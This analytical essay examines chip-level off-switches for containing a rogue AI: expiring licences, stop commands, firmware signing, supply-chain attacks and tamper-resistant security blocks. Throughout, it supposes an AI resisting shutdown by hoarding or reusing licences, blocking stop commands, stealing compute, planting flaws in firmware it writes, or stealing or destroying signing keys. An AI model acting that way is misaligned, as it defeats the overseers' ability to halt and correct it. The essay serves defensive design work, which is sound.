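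It is less clear whether a rogue copy could support itself financially. *The Agentic Clusterfuck* argues that a lone copy couldn't earn enough to keep running, because any firm could start a new AI worker for less than the copy would need. It argues that crime wouldn't support the copy either, since cartels and hostile intelligence agencies would run their own models more cheaply. This argument is persuasive for an AI that pays for its computing power, but much less so for one that steals it. The same essay describes computer worms driven by AI agents as "basically bound to happen", and a worm runs on its victims' machines. Such a worm could do a lot of damage without matching the best models in general ability, although defenders using those models may fix the vulnerabilities it relies on.

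The sceptics' case is also weaker if AI companies stop advancing, because a rogue AI with little hardware falls behind only while others move ahead. A pause in AI development would let it catch up. The usual reply is that governments strong enough to enforce a pause could also restrict a rogue AI's access to chips. That may be so, but enforcing a pause on companies, which have staff and known addresses, is easier than finding rogue agents, which have neither.

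If survival and scale are separate, compute denial can be worth doing even when it has little chance of removing every copy. Cutting an AI from 100 sites to one could end a large coordinated attack. But responders would have to keep denying it compute, since a survivor that doubled its hardware every month would be back to 64 sites in six months. Leaders who insisted on certainty that no copy remained might feel driven to black out the electricity grid, but if they aimed only to keep the AI small, they could often stop at far less harmful measures.

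## Stop commands and expiring licences

To keep a rogue AI small, responders would have to take hardware away from it repeatedly, often at sites where they have no staff. Several researchers have proposed building an off-switch into AI chips. The switch could be a stop command, which is a signed message that tells a running chip to halt. A chip that doesn't receive the message keeps working. Another option is an expiring licence, which permits a limited amount of use and is also signed. The chip halts when the licence runs out unless it has received a new one.

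A stop command usually has to pass through the data centre's network and the server that houses the chip. An AI that controls either one can block the command. Responders would also want to disconnect a compromised site at once to stop the AI from copying itself elsewhere, but this would cut off their own stop command. They could send someone to enter the command by hand, but that person could unplug the server instead.

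Expiring licences are fail-closed, meaning that a chip at a disconnected site shuts off when its current licence runs out. The AI gains nothing by blocking messages, because it needs the renewal message to keep the chip running. It must instead obtain a valid signature, which is much harder than interfering with a network as long as the signing keys are secure.

If a chip doesn't reply to a stop command, responders can't tell whether it halted or the AI blocked the order. With an expiring licence, they can calculate how much more work the chip can do without a renewal, even after they lose contact with it.

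Stop commands do have advantages. They can take effect in seconds, single out one machine, and leave everyone undisturbed in normal times. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want both methods available for halting dangerous training runs. They suggest hardware that shuts down large clusters remotely or automatically above a set threshold, and they list licensing among the other tools. They concede that not all their proposals are ready to deploy, particularly those that change the hardware.

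OpenAI's Control Room already works much like a licence that lasts no more than 35 seconds. This is practical for one company on its own network, but if a regulator issued such short licences to every data centre in a country, they would all halt within a minute whenever the regulator's servers failed.

### Petrie's offline licensing design

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licensing scheme in enough detail to show where it might fail. Petrie builds on two January 2024 reports, one by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and one by Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. He wanted the simplest version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. He aimed to make smuggled chips useless, so the adversary he considered was a chip's owner, not an AI.

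"Offline" means the chip needs no permanent connection to the regulator. The owner can apply for licences, by email if necessary, and load them onto machines that never connect to the internet. Each licence is a small file containing the identity of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's operations. The regulator signs the file with a private key. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one.

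Petrie chose clock cycles because they track running time closely and every AI chip can count them. A scheme that only turns chips on or off doesn't need finer measures, such as the number of arithmetic operations.

1. On starting up, it verifies that its firmware is genuine and then looks for a licence in its memory.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a reasonable figure (not negative, for example) and that the signature is valid.
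3. If no licence passes, it reports that it needs one and refuses to compute.
4. If a licence passes, it records the number as used and then adds the allowance to a meter.
5. As it works, the meter counts down.
6. When the meter reaches zero, it halts and looks for another licence.

In step 4, the chip records the number before it adds the allowance, so a power failure between the two wastes a licence instead of letting the chip use it twice. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues warn designers in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) that an attacker may time a power cut to interrupt the chip while it is updating such a record.

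Turning the chip off also erases any unused allowance on its licence. This is a nuisance for honest owners, but it helps in an emergency. If responders briefly cut the power to a site, its chips can't resume work without new licences, even if the backup generators start.

Because each licence names a chip, a regulator can stop renewing the licences for specific chips, but it has to know which ones the AI is using. A company with an undetected rogue AI on its servers would keep renewing its licences, probably automatically, and the AI would keep running on them. Petrie notes that regulators could also delay licences more broadly if they discovered very dangerous capabilities. That would eventually stop an AI that nobody had located, as long as it was using licensed chips, but it would also stop everyone else's licensed chips.

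### How long a chip keeps running

Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. A data-centre chip running at about 1.7 gigahertz (1.7 billion cycles a second) would use these up in 10<sup>15</sup> / (1.7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days.

The worst case for responders is a chip that has just started a new licence when renewals cease. If it also has *k* spare licences in memory, each allowing *L* cycles, and runs at *f* cycles a second, the longest it can continue is

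(*k* + 1) × *L* / *f*.

With no spares, that is 6.8 days. With one spare it is nearly 14 days, and with 51 it is almost a year. An AI could extend these times by running the chip more slowly, but it would get no extra computation, because the licence limits the work the chip can do. Responders who need a deadline therefore have to allow for the chip's lowest speed.

Most chips would stop sooner than the worst case. If their renewal dates were spread evenly and they had no spare licences, half would stop within 3.4 days. A large rogue deployment would therefore shrink steadily over the week, so the licences would be useful even before the last chip stopped.

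The countdown begins only when the regulator stops issuing licences, so any delay in noticing the AI gives it more time to run. With a delay of six days, as in the Hugging Face case, a chip with no spare licences could run for nearly 13 days. That intrusion was over within three days, so a weekly licence might well not have interrupted it. Weekly licences are better suited to preventing an AI from establishing a long-term presence than to stopping an attack already under way.

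### Short licences and long ones

Shorter licences are the obvious remedy, but they make accidental denials more likely. If the licensing service fails, a chip receives no valid licence, just as in a deliberate denial. Owners would want spare licences to cover such failures, and a rogue AI could use them too.

A chip with *k* spare licences can always survive an outage that lasts no longer than those spares, even if its current licence is about to expire. If owners insist that their chips survive a seven-day outage, the spares must last at least seven days.

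| Licence length | Spares needed | Longest run after renewals cease | Licences used per chip each year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 days | 1 | 14 days | 52 |
| 1 day | 7 | 8 days | 365 |
| 1 hour | 168 | 7 days and 1 hour | 8,760 |

Daily licences are much better than weekly ones here, but hourly licences are only slightly better than daily ones. No licence length brings the longest run below seven days, because the owners have asked for seven days of protection against outages. Before choosing a licence length, a regulator therefore has to decide how long the chips may keep running during an outage.

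If a licensing scheme allows no spare licences, every failed renewal halts a chip. In a cluster of 100,000 chips where one renewal in a million fails, weekly licences would cause about five unplanned halts a year and hourly licences nearly 900. O'Gara and colleagues similarly argue that false alarms from anti-tampering hardware could disrupt training in a cluster of thousands of chips, even if they were rare on any single chip. They list the right size for a licence as an open research question.

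The chip's memory may also rule out very short licences. Petrie suggests recording used licences securely in electronic fuses, each of which can be changed only once. He guesses that an existing chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If each licence used up one bit, 100 bits would last less than two years with weekly licences. For 100 bits to last five years, the average licence would have to run for about 18 days. Petrie proposes putting a larger allowance in each licence, but this also gives a rogue AI more time after the last renewal.

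### Hoarded and reused licences

An AI that expected a shutdown would want to collect spare licences while renewals were still arriving. Petrie's licences run out through use and have no expiry date, so one stored for a year would still work. The licences are numbered, and a chip rejects any numbered below one it has already used, but this does little to prevent stockpiling because an AI could use its reserve in order.

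Petrie proposes that regulators demand proof of use before they issue more licences. The chip would send an attestation, a signed report on its own state, showing that it had used its earlier licences. The regulator could then cap the number of spare licences, so the regulator rather than the AI would choose *k* in the formula. This works only if the AI can't forge the report, which depends on the security of the firmware and of the chip's own key.

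Proof of use doesn't address a reserve of licences that the regulator has approved. Petrie suggests choosing the number of licences per chip so that owners aren't overburdened and regulators can still halt the chips in an emergency, but he doesn't give a number. A year's supply would greatly reduce paperwork, but an AI that took over the chip just after delivery could run for a year.

Reuse is a worse problem than hoarding because it removes the limit. If a chip records used licences in ordinary rewritable memory, someone could restore an earlier version of the record, and the chip would accept the same licence again. Signing the record would prevent forgeries, but an old record would still have a genuine signature. A counter that can only go up solves this, which is the reason for using fuses. To stop one licence from working on many chips, each chip also needs an identity that nobody can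 alter.

For chips with no suitable memory, Petrie proposes that the chip generate a request containing fresh random data each time it starts up. The owner passes the request to the regulator, which signs and returns it. The chip then runs for a set number of operations before it needs another signature. A reply to an old request won't match the new random data, so the chip doesn't need a record of past licences.

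Petrie presents this as a defence against reuse. It would also prevent hoarding if the chip accepted only a reply to its latest request, since the regulator can't sign random data that doesn't exist yet. But honest owners couldn't keep spare licences either. If a chip requested its next licence halfway through the current one, it could keep running through an outage of half a licence period, and for at most one and a half periods after the regulator stopped signing. With one-day licences, those limits would be 12 hours and 36 hours. This design seems the better choice for an emergency stop, if the regulator can keep its service running almost without interruption.

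All of these defences assume that the meter counts correctly and that the chip halts when its allowance reaches zero. Petrie suggests comparing several readings and discarding the remaining allowance if they disagree. He also suggests tying the usage checks to operations that the chip must perform often. His paper is least developed on protecting the halting mechanism itself, where he says only that the defences will depend on how engineers build it.

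He worries most about attacks that someone could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips, and less about attacks requiring expensive equipment and delicate work on each one. A rogue AI without human helpers would find physical attacks harder than a smuggler would. But it might be better than most smugglers at finding a firmware flaw, and could then exploit it on every chip that had it.

### What exists by late 2026

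*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, CNAS, 2024) notes that AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already sell chips with many of the required security features. Apple uses such features to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Some companies already use hardware operating licences commercially. CNAS proposes putting a dedicated security module on every high-performance data-centre chip, which would stop the chip from running unless its firmware and any licence it needs were up to date.

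Nvidia's documentation for the H100, a widely used AI chip, describes firmware verification and protection against reinstalling older firmware. Petrie inferred from this that the H100 has the most important features his design needs, though he couldn't tell how much secure memory was free. He roughly estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that existing chips could have licensing within a year. CNAS expected adequate hardware security to take leading firms 18 months to four years. Petrie accepted that a firmware-only version would be open to physical attack, so the two estimates are for different levels of protection.

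More than two years later, chip licensing was still a proposal. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, published in September 2026, reported that no single button can shut off AI, and described the CNAS scheme as buildable but in need of hardening. Companies had introduced other kinds of controls. OpenAI required staff who received an alert about a dangerous agent to pause its activity unless they identified a false alarm within 30 minutes. The software firm MuleSoft sold an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs, for a single request or for a whole company's account. Blocking credentials can stop an agent from using a company's services, but it doesn't switch off the chips, so it would not stop a copy running on somebody else's hardware.

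American legislation has concentrated on tracking chips. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require security mechanisms on advanced AI chips before export. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, these could include export certificates, software authentication and periodic location checks through a server. A House committee passed a broader version in March 2026. Its definition of these mechanisms, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), also covers physical measures and periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman points out that one such measure could be enough to meet the requirement. The Commerce Department would choose among the measures and have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

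The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but its prospects had improved. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. She writes that the chip bill directs the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced chips sent abroad. A chipmaker could comply with either requirement without being able to turn off any chips. The committee's version also applied only to chips going to or moving within foreign countries, so it would have excluded chips that American companies install at home.

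Even tracking was controversial. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in an interview relayed by Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could track its chips. Foster said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

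On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced stricter export-compliance measures. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company will require neoclouds (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets Nvidia verify the identity and location of chips during government inspections. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply. O'Gara and colleagues give a similar number of chips as typical for training a single frontier model, so the coverage is small compared with the world's supply.

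Fleet Intelligence could help responders find hardware, which they must do before they can deny licences selectively. Nvidia has not presented it as a way to disable chips, and has opposed building kill switches into them. In August 2025, the company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

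A licensing scheme becomes less effective the longer it is delayed, because manufacturers keep adding to the stock of unlicensed chips. O'Gara and colleagues therefore especially value methods that can be added to chips already in use. Petrie's firmware update is one, but somebody has to persuade or compel the owners to install it. He suggests making installation a condition of favourable treatment for future chip purchases, or of keeping the warranty, with an attestation from each chip as proof.

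## Firmware updates and signing keys

If a firmware update can install a licensing scheme, another can remove it. Petrie's design keeps the meter, the licence check and the regulator's public key in the chip's firmware. Anyone who could get the chip to accept different firmware could delete the check or replace the regulator's key with their own. The chipmaker signs the firmware, so someone who stole its signing key could run the chip without licences, whereas stealing the regulator's key would only let them issue false ones. Stop commands have the same weakness, because the code that carries them out is also in the firmware.

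### From source code to a running chip

An update passes through six steps, and at each one everybody further along relies on something they usually can't check for themselves.

| Step | What the later steps trust | What a compromise would allow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source code | The programmers, their accounts and any outside code they use | A flaw or hidden function in every later version |
| Review | The reviewers' attention and independence | A harmful change that passes as a routine one |
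| Build (turning source code into the file the chip runs) | The build machines and their tools | A harmful file made from clean source code |
| Signing | The private key and everyone who can request a signature | Any file could pass as the chipmaker's own |
| Distribution | The servers and accounts that deliver the file | Chips receive an old file, an altered one or none |
| Start-up check | Permanent code and keys inside the chip | Unsigned firmware runs, however careful the earlier steps were |

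The start-up check is called secure boot. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how it works on Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, and on the newer Blackwell chips. A small security processor starts as soon as the chip has power, running code from read-only memory. The server then gives it the location of the next piece of firmware, along with a signature. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts that piece, which verifies and loads the main firmware. An AI that controls the server could withhold the firmware or supply a false version, but it couldn't skip the check, because the security processor runs independently of the server's own processor. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, add that once the firmware is loaded, the hardware prevents changes to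 it until the next reset.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that designers should sort attackers by ability instead of labelling a chip "tamper-proof" or not. Some attackers can realistically exploit mostly logical weaknesses, such as weak secure boot or mistakes in the code that validates licences, which existing techniques can in principle fix. A rogue AI with no helpers on site would probably belong in this group.

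Secure boot should catch a firmware file that someone altered after the chipmaker signed it, but it can't catch one that was already harmful when signed.

### Attacks on other update channels

Attackers broke into the build system of SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, before it sent out updates containing their backdoor in 2020. They swapped in their own code during the build, so the programmers' copy was unchanged and the company signed the updates as usual, giving them the genuine signature that customers relied on. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, although the attackers exploited far fewer. Nearly nine months passed before the security firm FireEye found the backdoor while investigating a break-in on its own network.

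The attack on xz, a compression tool included in most Linux systems, came from a contributor who began sending in patches in late 2021, later earned the right to publish releases, and in early 2024 put out two versions with a hidden backdoor. Part of the backdoor was in the packaged release files but not in the public repository that a reviewer would normally read. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on his test machine were taking about half a second too long and traced the delay to xz. By then the bad versions had reached mainly test editions of Linux. No check on the release process raised the alarm in either case.

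Later attacks were faster. The SC Media commentary *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* describes one from August 2026, in which someone took over the account behind keyv, a software library with about 127 million downloads a week. The poisoned releases carried valid signed provenance, a record of where and how a package was built. The record was accurate because the project's real build process had compiled the attacker's code. The malware then collected publishing credentials from automated build machines and used them to poison other packages. Within hours it had spread to more than 1,280 packages without a human attacker directing each step.

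On 2 November 2026 an attacker used a stolen key to upload fake updates for cPGuard, a security product for web servers. About 2,950 servers installed them in just over 70 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (2026). The maker, OPSShield, said the attack took about ten hours from the first probe to the fake update, and attributed that speed to AI tools. A chipmaker could limit the damage from a similar attack by sending each release to a few machines first and waiting before sending it to the rest, but this would delay urgent fixes.

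An attack on the backup program AOMEI Backupper was much harder to detect. Between April and July 2026, attackers repeatedly altered files on the maker's servers for five to ten minutes at a time, then restored the originals. Help Net Security's *AOMEI Backupper servers hijacked for minutes at a time to push backdoor* (2026) reports that the malicious package passed validation because the attackers had also supplied the checksum (a short fingerprint of the file) that the program expected. Researchers who checked the servers after the first alert found only clean files, but they knew something was wrong because security software on two customers' machines had recorded the files those machines received.

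None of these products was AI chip firmware. The cases are good evidence about source code, build systems and accounts, since chipmakers depend on these too. They are weaker evidence about the start-up check, which is stricter on a modern AI chip than it is for most ordinary software.

### Flaws in server controllers

The closest precedents for the start-up check come from baseboard management controllers, small computers inside servers that let staff control the power and install firmware remotely, even when the main system is off. In January 2025 Supermicro, a large server maker, disclosed a flaw that let modified controller firmware pass the signature check. The security firm Binarly bypassed the first two fixes. Ivanov (2026) writes in *Have you patched?* that Supermicro needed more than a year and three rounds of fixes to solve the problem. He considers the January 2026 fixes effective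 but found that Supermicro still used the same signing keys. Old, flawed releases therefore still had valid signatures, and only other checks blocked them.

Binarly's work was research, but attackers do exploit such controllers. PurePC's *Hakerzy mogą zainfekować płyty główne serwerów Supermicro nieusuwalnymi wirusami* notes that a flaw in AMI's controller firmware had become the first of its kind on the list of exploited vulnerabilities kept by the American cyber agency CISA. In August 2026 the security researcher HD Moore presented 123 confirmed flaws affecting eight vendors. These flaws would let an intruder easily get into roughly one in three controllers on internal networks, up from 12 per cent, according to Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*. Some of the affected devices managed a million dollars' worth of GPUs.

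An AI that took over one of these controllers would still face the AI chip's own secure boot. But it might be able to block a stop command, prevent an update or show the operator false information, though an expiring licence would still run out.

### Old releases with valid signatures

If a chipmaker signs a firmware release and later finds a serious flaw in it, the signature is still valid. Rollback protection deals with this by storing a minimum version number in memory where it can only go up. The chip refuses any firmware below the minimum.

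Petrie points out a gap in this defence. Suppose version 7 has a flaw that version 8 repairs. Publishing version 8 doesn't stop a chip whose minimum is still 7 from running the flawed version indefinitely. Somebody has to install version 8 and raise the minimum on that chip. If a rogue AI has taken over the data centre's administration, the AI decides whether that happens.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each licence should state the oldest firmware version it permits. A chip with older firmware would then stop when its current licence ran out. The length of the licence limits how long an operator can ignore an update, so with three-month licences a flawed version could stay in use for up to three months. This method fails if the flaw lets the chip ignore licences altogether, because the chip will also ignore the minimum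 version written in them.

Compulsory updates would also spread bad releases efficiently. Regulators would therefore want outsiders to examine a release before raising the minimum version, especially since that is hard to undo and operators sometimes need to return to an earlier version. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that one firmware version for its Hopper systems might cause a GPU to drop out during start-up in a particular security mode. It also says that customers using the security features can't count on returning to version 1.7.1 or earlier once they have version 1.8.0.

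A regulator can use attestation to check a chip's firmware remotely, by comparing the chip's signed report with reference values. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists fields including the hardware model, whether secure boot is on, whether the firmware version matches the reference file, and a one-time value that prevents someone from passing off an old report as new. Petrie would add the chip's minimum firmware version if the report doesn't already include it. But even a perfect attestation proves only that the chip is running a particular signed release. If that release contains a backdoor, the report will still be correct, as the provenance records were for keyv.

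### Reproducible builds and public logs

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file. Independent groups can then rebuild a release and compare the results. A compromised build machine like the one at SolarWinds would produce a file that didn't match the others, unless the attackers had also corrupted everyone else's tools. Rebuilding from the public repository should also have exposed the extra material in the xz packages, though it would not have revealed a flaw in the source code itself.

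Chipmakers generally keep their firmware source code secret, so they would have to give outside builders access to it. Petrie and Aarne propose putting the control logic on a small dedicated processor with an open-source design, which outsiders could inspect without seeing the rest of the chip's secrets.

A public log would make misuse of the signing key easier to detect. The chipmaker would add a fingerprint of each release to a public list from which nothing can be deleted, and chips would reject any release that wasn't on it. A thief with the signing key could still sign harmful firmware, but would have to add its fingerprint to the list before any chip would run it. Web browsers such as Chrome already require public logging of website certificates. A log would have made the AOMEI method much riskier for the attackers, because restoring the original files wouldn't have erased the log entry.

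However, somebody has to read the log and act on it in time. The fake cPGuard update reached nearly 3,000 servers in just over an hour. Requiring a wait of several days between logging an update and installing it would help, but a chipmaker repairing a flaw during an emergency would want an exception, and an attacker would try to use that exception.

### Code written by AI

Developers now have AI write much of their code, which creates another way into the first step of the chain. An AI that expected people to try to shut it down one day could leave a weakness in firmware, or in the tools that build it, long before any crisis. The weakness might look like an ordinary mistake. Unauthorized access can also go unnoticed for months. *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in October 2026 that a hacker had used a developer's account to replace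 a cloud provider's release files, and that researchers had traced the account's compromise to March.

It's unclear how useful a planted flaw would be to an AI. In METR's tests in early 2026, agents were poor at hiding and at anticipating an opponent. A model also usually keeps no memory between separate jobs, so a later copy might have to find the flaw again, although it might have a good idea of where to look if it reasoned as the earlier copy had. Planting flaws may also be unnecessary, because an AI that was good enough at finding accidental ones could use those instead. Ivanov gives no sign that anyone planted the flaws in Supermicro's controllers, yet they survived repeated attempts at repair.

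The same precautions help against deliberate and accidental flaws. The code that enforces the off-switch should be small enough for people to examine line by line, and it should be tested in ways that don't depend on trusting its author. One such method is formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets a written specification. Petrie and Aarne report that the security logic on some of Nvidia's on-chip processors appears to have been formally verified already. A proof covers only what the specification mentions, so people still have to get the specification right. AI reviewers can also help, preferably using a different model from the one that wrote the code, since two copies of one model may share a blind spot or a motive.

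### Quorum signing

If one key can approve firmware or licences, an attacker needs only that key. Petrie and Aarne describe chips that would accept an update only with valid signatures from *k* of *n* authorised parties. Petrie had earlier suggested a similar rule for licences, perhaps requiring signatures from two-thirds of the approved regulators.

Suppose there are five key holders, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being compromised. An attacker can forge a three-signature approval after compromising three, four or all five of them. The probability is

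10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.00116,

or about 0.12 per cent. With a single key it would be 5 per cent.

An attacker can also block an approval by making compromised key holders withhold their signatures. If approval requires *k* of *n* signatures, at least *n* − *k* + 1 holders must withhold theirs.

| Signatures required out of five | Chance that an attacker can forge approval | Chance that an attacker can block approval |
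| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

When a chip's licence expires, a rogue AI must forge a new one to keep running. Requiring four signatures instead of three cuts the chance of forgery from 0.12 per cent to 0.003 per cent. The higher threshold also makes it easier to block a licence, but blocking halts the chip, which harms honest owners and still stops the AI.

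Stop commands reverse the risks, because a forged command halts chips that should be running and a blocked one lets the AI keep operating. The same move from three signatures to four makes blocking about 20 times as likely. A regulator that used both methods would therefore want different thresholds, perhaps four signatures for a licence and two for a stop command. The lower threshold would make false stops more likely, and an AI could use them against computers that people needed for their defence. As a compromise, the regulator could let two signers halt a chip for a day and require more signatures to extend the halt.

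The table overstates how reliable stop commands are because it gives an attacker the same odds of silencing a signer as of forging a signature. Silencing a signer may only require breaking a connection, while forging a signature requires control of the key. If an attacker had a 20 per cent chance of silencing each key holder, it could block a command that needs three signatures about 6 per cent of the time and one that needs four about 26 per cent of the time.

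Firmware updates need protection because an attacker could forge one to remove the off-switch or block one to leave a known flaw in place. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a large majority for an update to the whole system and fewer signatures for changing a setting within a fixed range. They would also allow an update to change who can approve later updates. This would be useful if a key holder ceased to exist, but an attacker who forged such an update could make its own keys the only valid ones. Changes to the signing rules should therefore have the highest threshold.

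These figures assume that the holders fail independently. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that one flaw exposes all five keys, perhaps because every holder bought the same signing device. The chance of forging three signatures then rises to about 1.1 per cent, and requiring all five would only lower it to about 1 per cent. Using different devices would reduce the risk more than raising the threshold. Each holder should also rebuild the release before signing it, because if all five approved a file from the same compromised build machine, the attacker wouldn't need any of their keys.

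### Stolen keys and destroyed keys

Keeping a signing key offline makes it much harder for an AI to steal. *Governable AI* (2025) proposes signing terminals with no network connection, which staff could leave switched off between uses. Each signer would carry a small device that creates the private key internally and never releases it. Offline signing suits firmware because chipmakers release new versions infrequently.

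*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of separate licence checks into each chip. One of its calculations assumes a million chips with 1,000 checks each and two licences per check per day, which comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Automated systems would have to sign these licences, using keys that are always available. Human key holders could approve a daily list of chips allowed to renew their licences, but the list wouldn't protect against someone who stole the automated keys.

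In this later design, the public key that checks licences is built into the chip's circuitry. A firmware update can't replace it, so the chipmaker's signing key can no longer be used to override the regulator's. But if someone stole the regulator's private key, nobody could replace the public key, and the thief could issue licences for as long as the chips lasted. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would expose only one batch. If the public key were in firmware, the chipmaker could recover by sending out an update with a new key. OPSShield is doing something comparable by reissuing every cPGuard licence key pair after the November attack.

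Destroying a key can be as serious as stealing it. If every copy of the private key disappeared, nobody could sign another licence, and chips with the matching key in their circuits would stop permanently. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places, but each backup could also be stolen. Suppose each copy has a 2 per cent chance of theft and a 10 per cent chance of destruction, independently of the others. Going from one copy to three would lower the chance of losing the key from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but raise the chance of theft from 2 per cent to nearly 6 per cent. A quorum avoids much of this trade-off. If any three of five separate keys are enough to sign a licence, the system can survive the loss of two keys or the theft of two.

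An AI that ran entirely on chips that needed licences would have little reason to destroy the keys that sign those licences, since its own chips would stop too. If it also had hardware that didn't need licences, it could destroy the keys, or threaten to, in order to disable other people's AI systems. Any AI that expected a shutdown would benefit from destroying the keys that sign stop commands, because nobody could then order its chips to halt. Backups are therefore especially important for those keys. Preventing theft matters more for licence-signing keys, because a stolen one could keep the AI running.

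## Physical tampering with chips

An adversary that can't forge a licence or a firmware update can still try to tamper with the chip itself. It might cut the circuit that enforces the licence, disturb that circuit while it checks a signature, or read a secret key out of memory. Most such attacks need a skilled person with laboratory equipment and physical access to the chip, who has to repeat the work on every chip. *Evaluating Precursor’s Hardware Security*, from bunnie studios, puts the cost of a laboratory for extracting keys at a few million dollars, and the cost of each further device at about $10,000 once the staff have worked out where that model keeps its keys. Extracting keys from AI chips could cost more or less, but at that price 10,000 chips would cost $100 million.

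A government has the means to tamper with chips physically. It has laboratories, owns the chips it wants to alter, and may have helped to design or manufacture them. Petrie and Aarne consider a state that openly breaks a treaty and sets thousands of experts to work on its own chips. A rogue AI starts with no laboratory and no way to do physical work itself. It might be very good at working out where to cut a chip, but it would need people to do the cutting, and any of them could expose it.

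That protection doesn't cover every attack on hardware. Plundervolt used software to change a processor's voltage until it made errors, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists it among the known weaknesses of Intel's secure processors. Designers therefore have to keep a chip's voltage controls away from any software that an AI could take over. A rogue AI could also benefit from other people's tampering. If a smuggler or a government had unlocked 10,000 chips for its own use, an AI that broke into that network would find that none of them had a working off-switch.

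### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

In a firmware licensing scheme, an attacker who defeats the single licence check gains full use of the chip. Petrie's embedded off-switch instead spreads thousands of separate checks, which he calls security blocks, among the circuits that do the computing. Each block does a simple job that the chip needs, such as routing data in one direction or another. It also issues its own random challenges and keeps its own licence meter, and it stops doing its job when the meter reaches zero. If enough blocks stop, the chip's results are useless.

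Most of a block is the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates. Petrie estimates that the whole block needs just under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes 40,000 transistors as a tight budget for each block, because the block also needs protection against people who measure its power use or disturb its voltage. But the chip has room for larger blocks. If each were ten times as large, 10,000 of them would take up 5 per cent of the chip, and 1,000 would take up 0.5 per cent. Fitting them into a crowded layout may be harder than finding the space, and Petrie accepts that they could complicate the chip's physical design.

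He argues that this arrangement reverses the usual problem in computer security, where the defender has to stop every attack and the attacker needs only one success. Here the attacker has to disable every block without damaging the logic beside it. If each attempt works 99.9 per cent of the time, the attacker would disable all the blocks on 37 per cent of chips with 1,000 blocks (0.999<sup>1,000</sup>), but on only about one in 22,000 chips with 10,000 blocks.

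Petrie says in one place that the attacker must defeat every block, and in another that they must defeat the majority. In the example with 10,000 blocks, an average of ten would remain locked or damaged, and the chip might still be useful if software could avoid the parts those ten control. The strength of the design depends on whether it makes that impossible, which has to be tested.

The adversary he mainly considers is a secret, non-government project with a budget of about $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That allows $100,000 per chip, so the blocks have to make tampering far more expensive than the $10,000 key extraction above. A rogue AI with a few human helpers might want only 100 chips, and the helpers could spend weeks on each. The off-switch is therefore better at limiting how many chips such an AI can use than at denying it chips entirely.

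### Flaws that all the blocks share

If a chip has 10,000 blocks of the same design, a single flaw could open all of them, and adding more blocks wouldn't make an attacker less likely to find it. Petrie would therefore mix several designs on each chip, using different signature algorithms and, in some blocks, no random number generator or no cryptography. If three designs each had an independent 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, and the chip needed all three kinds of block to work, the chance that all three would fail would be one in a million. The real figure would be higher, since the same engineers and design tools might introduce the same mistake into all three.

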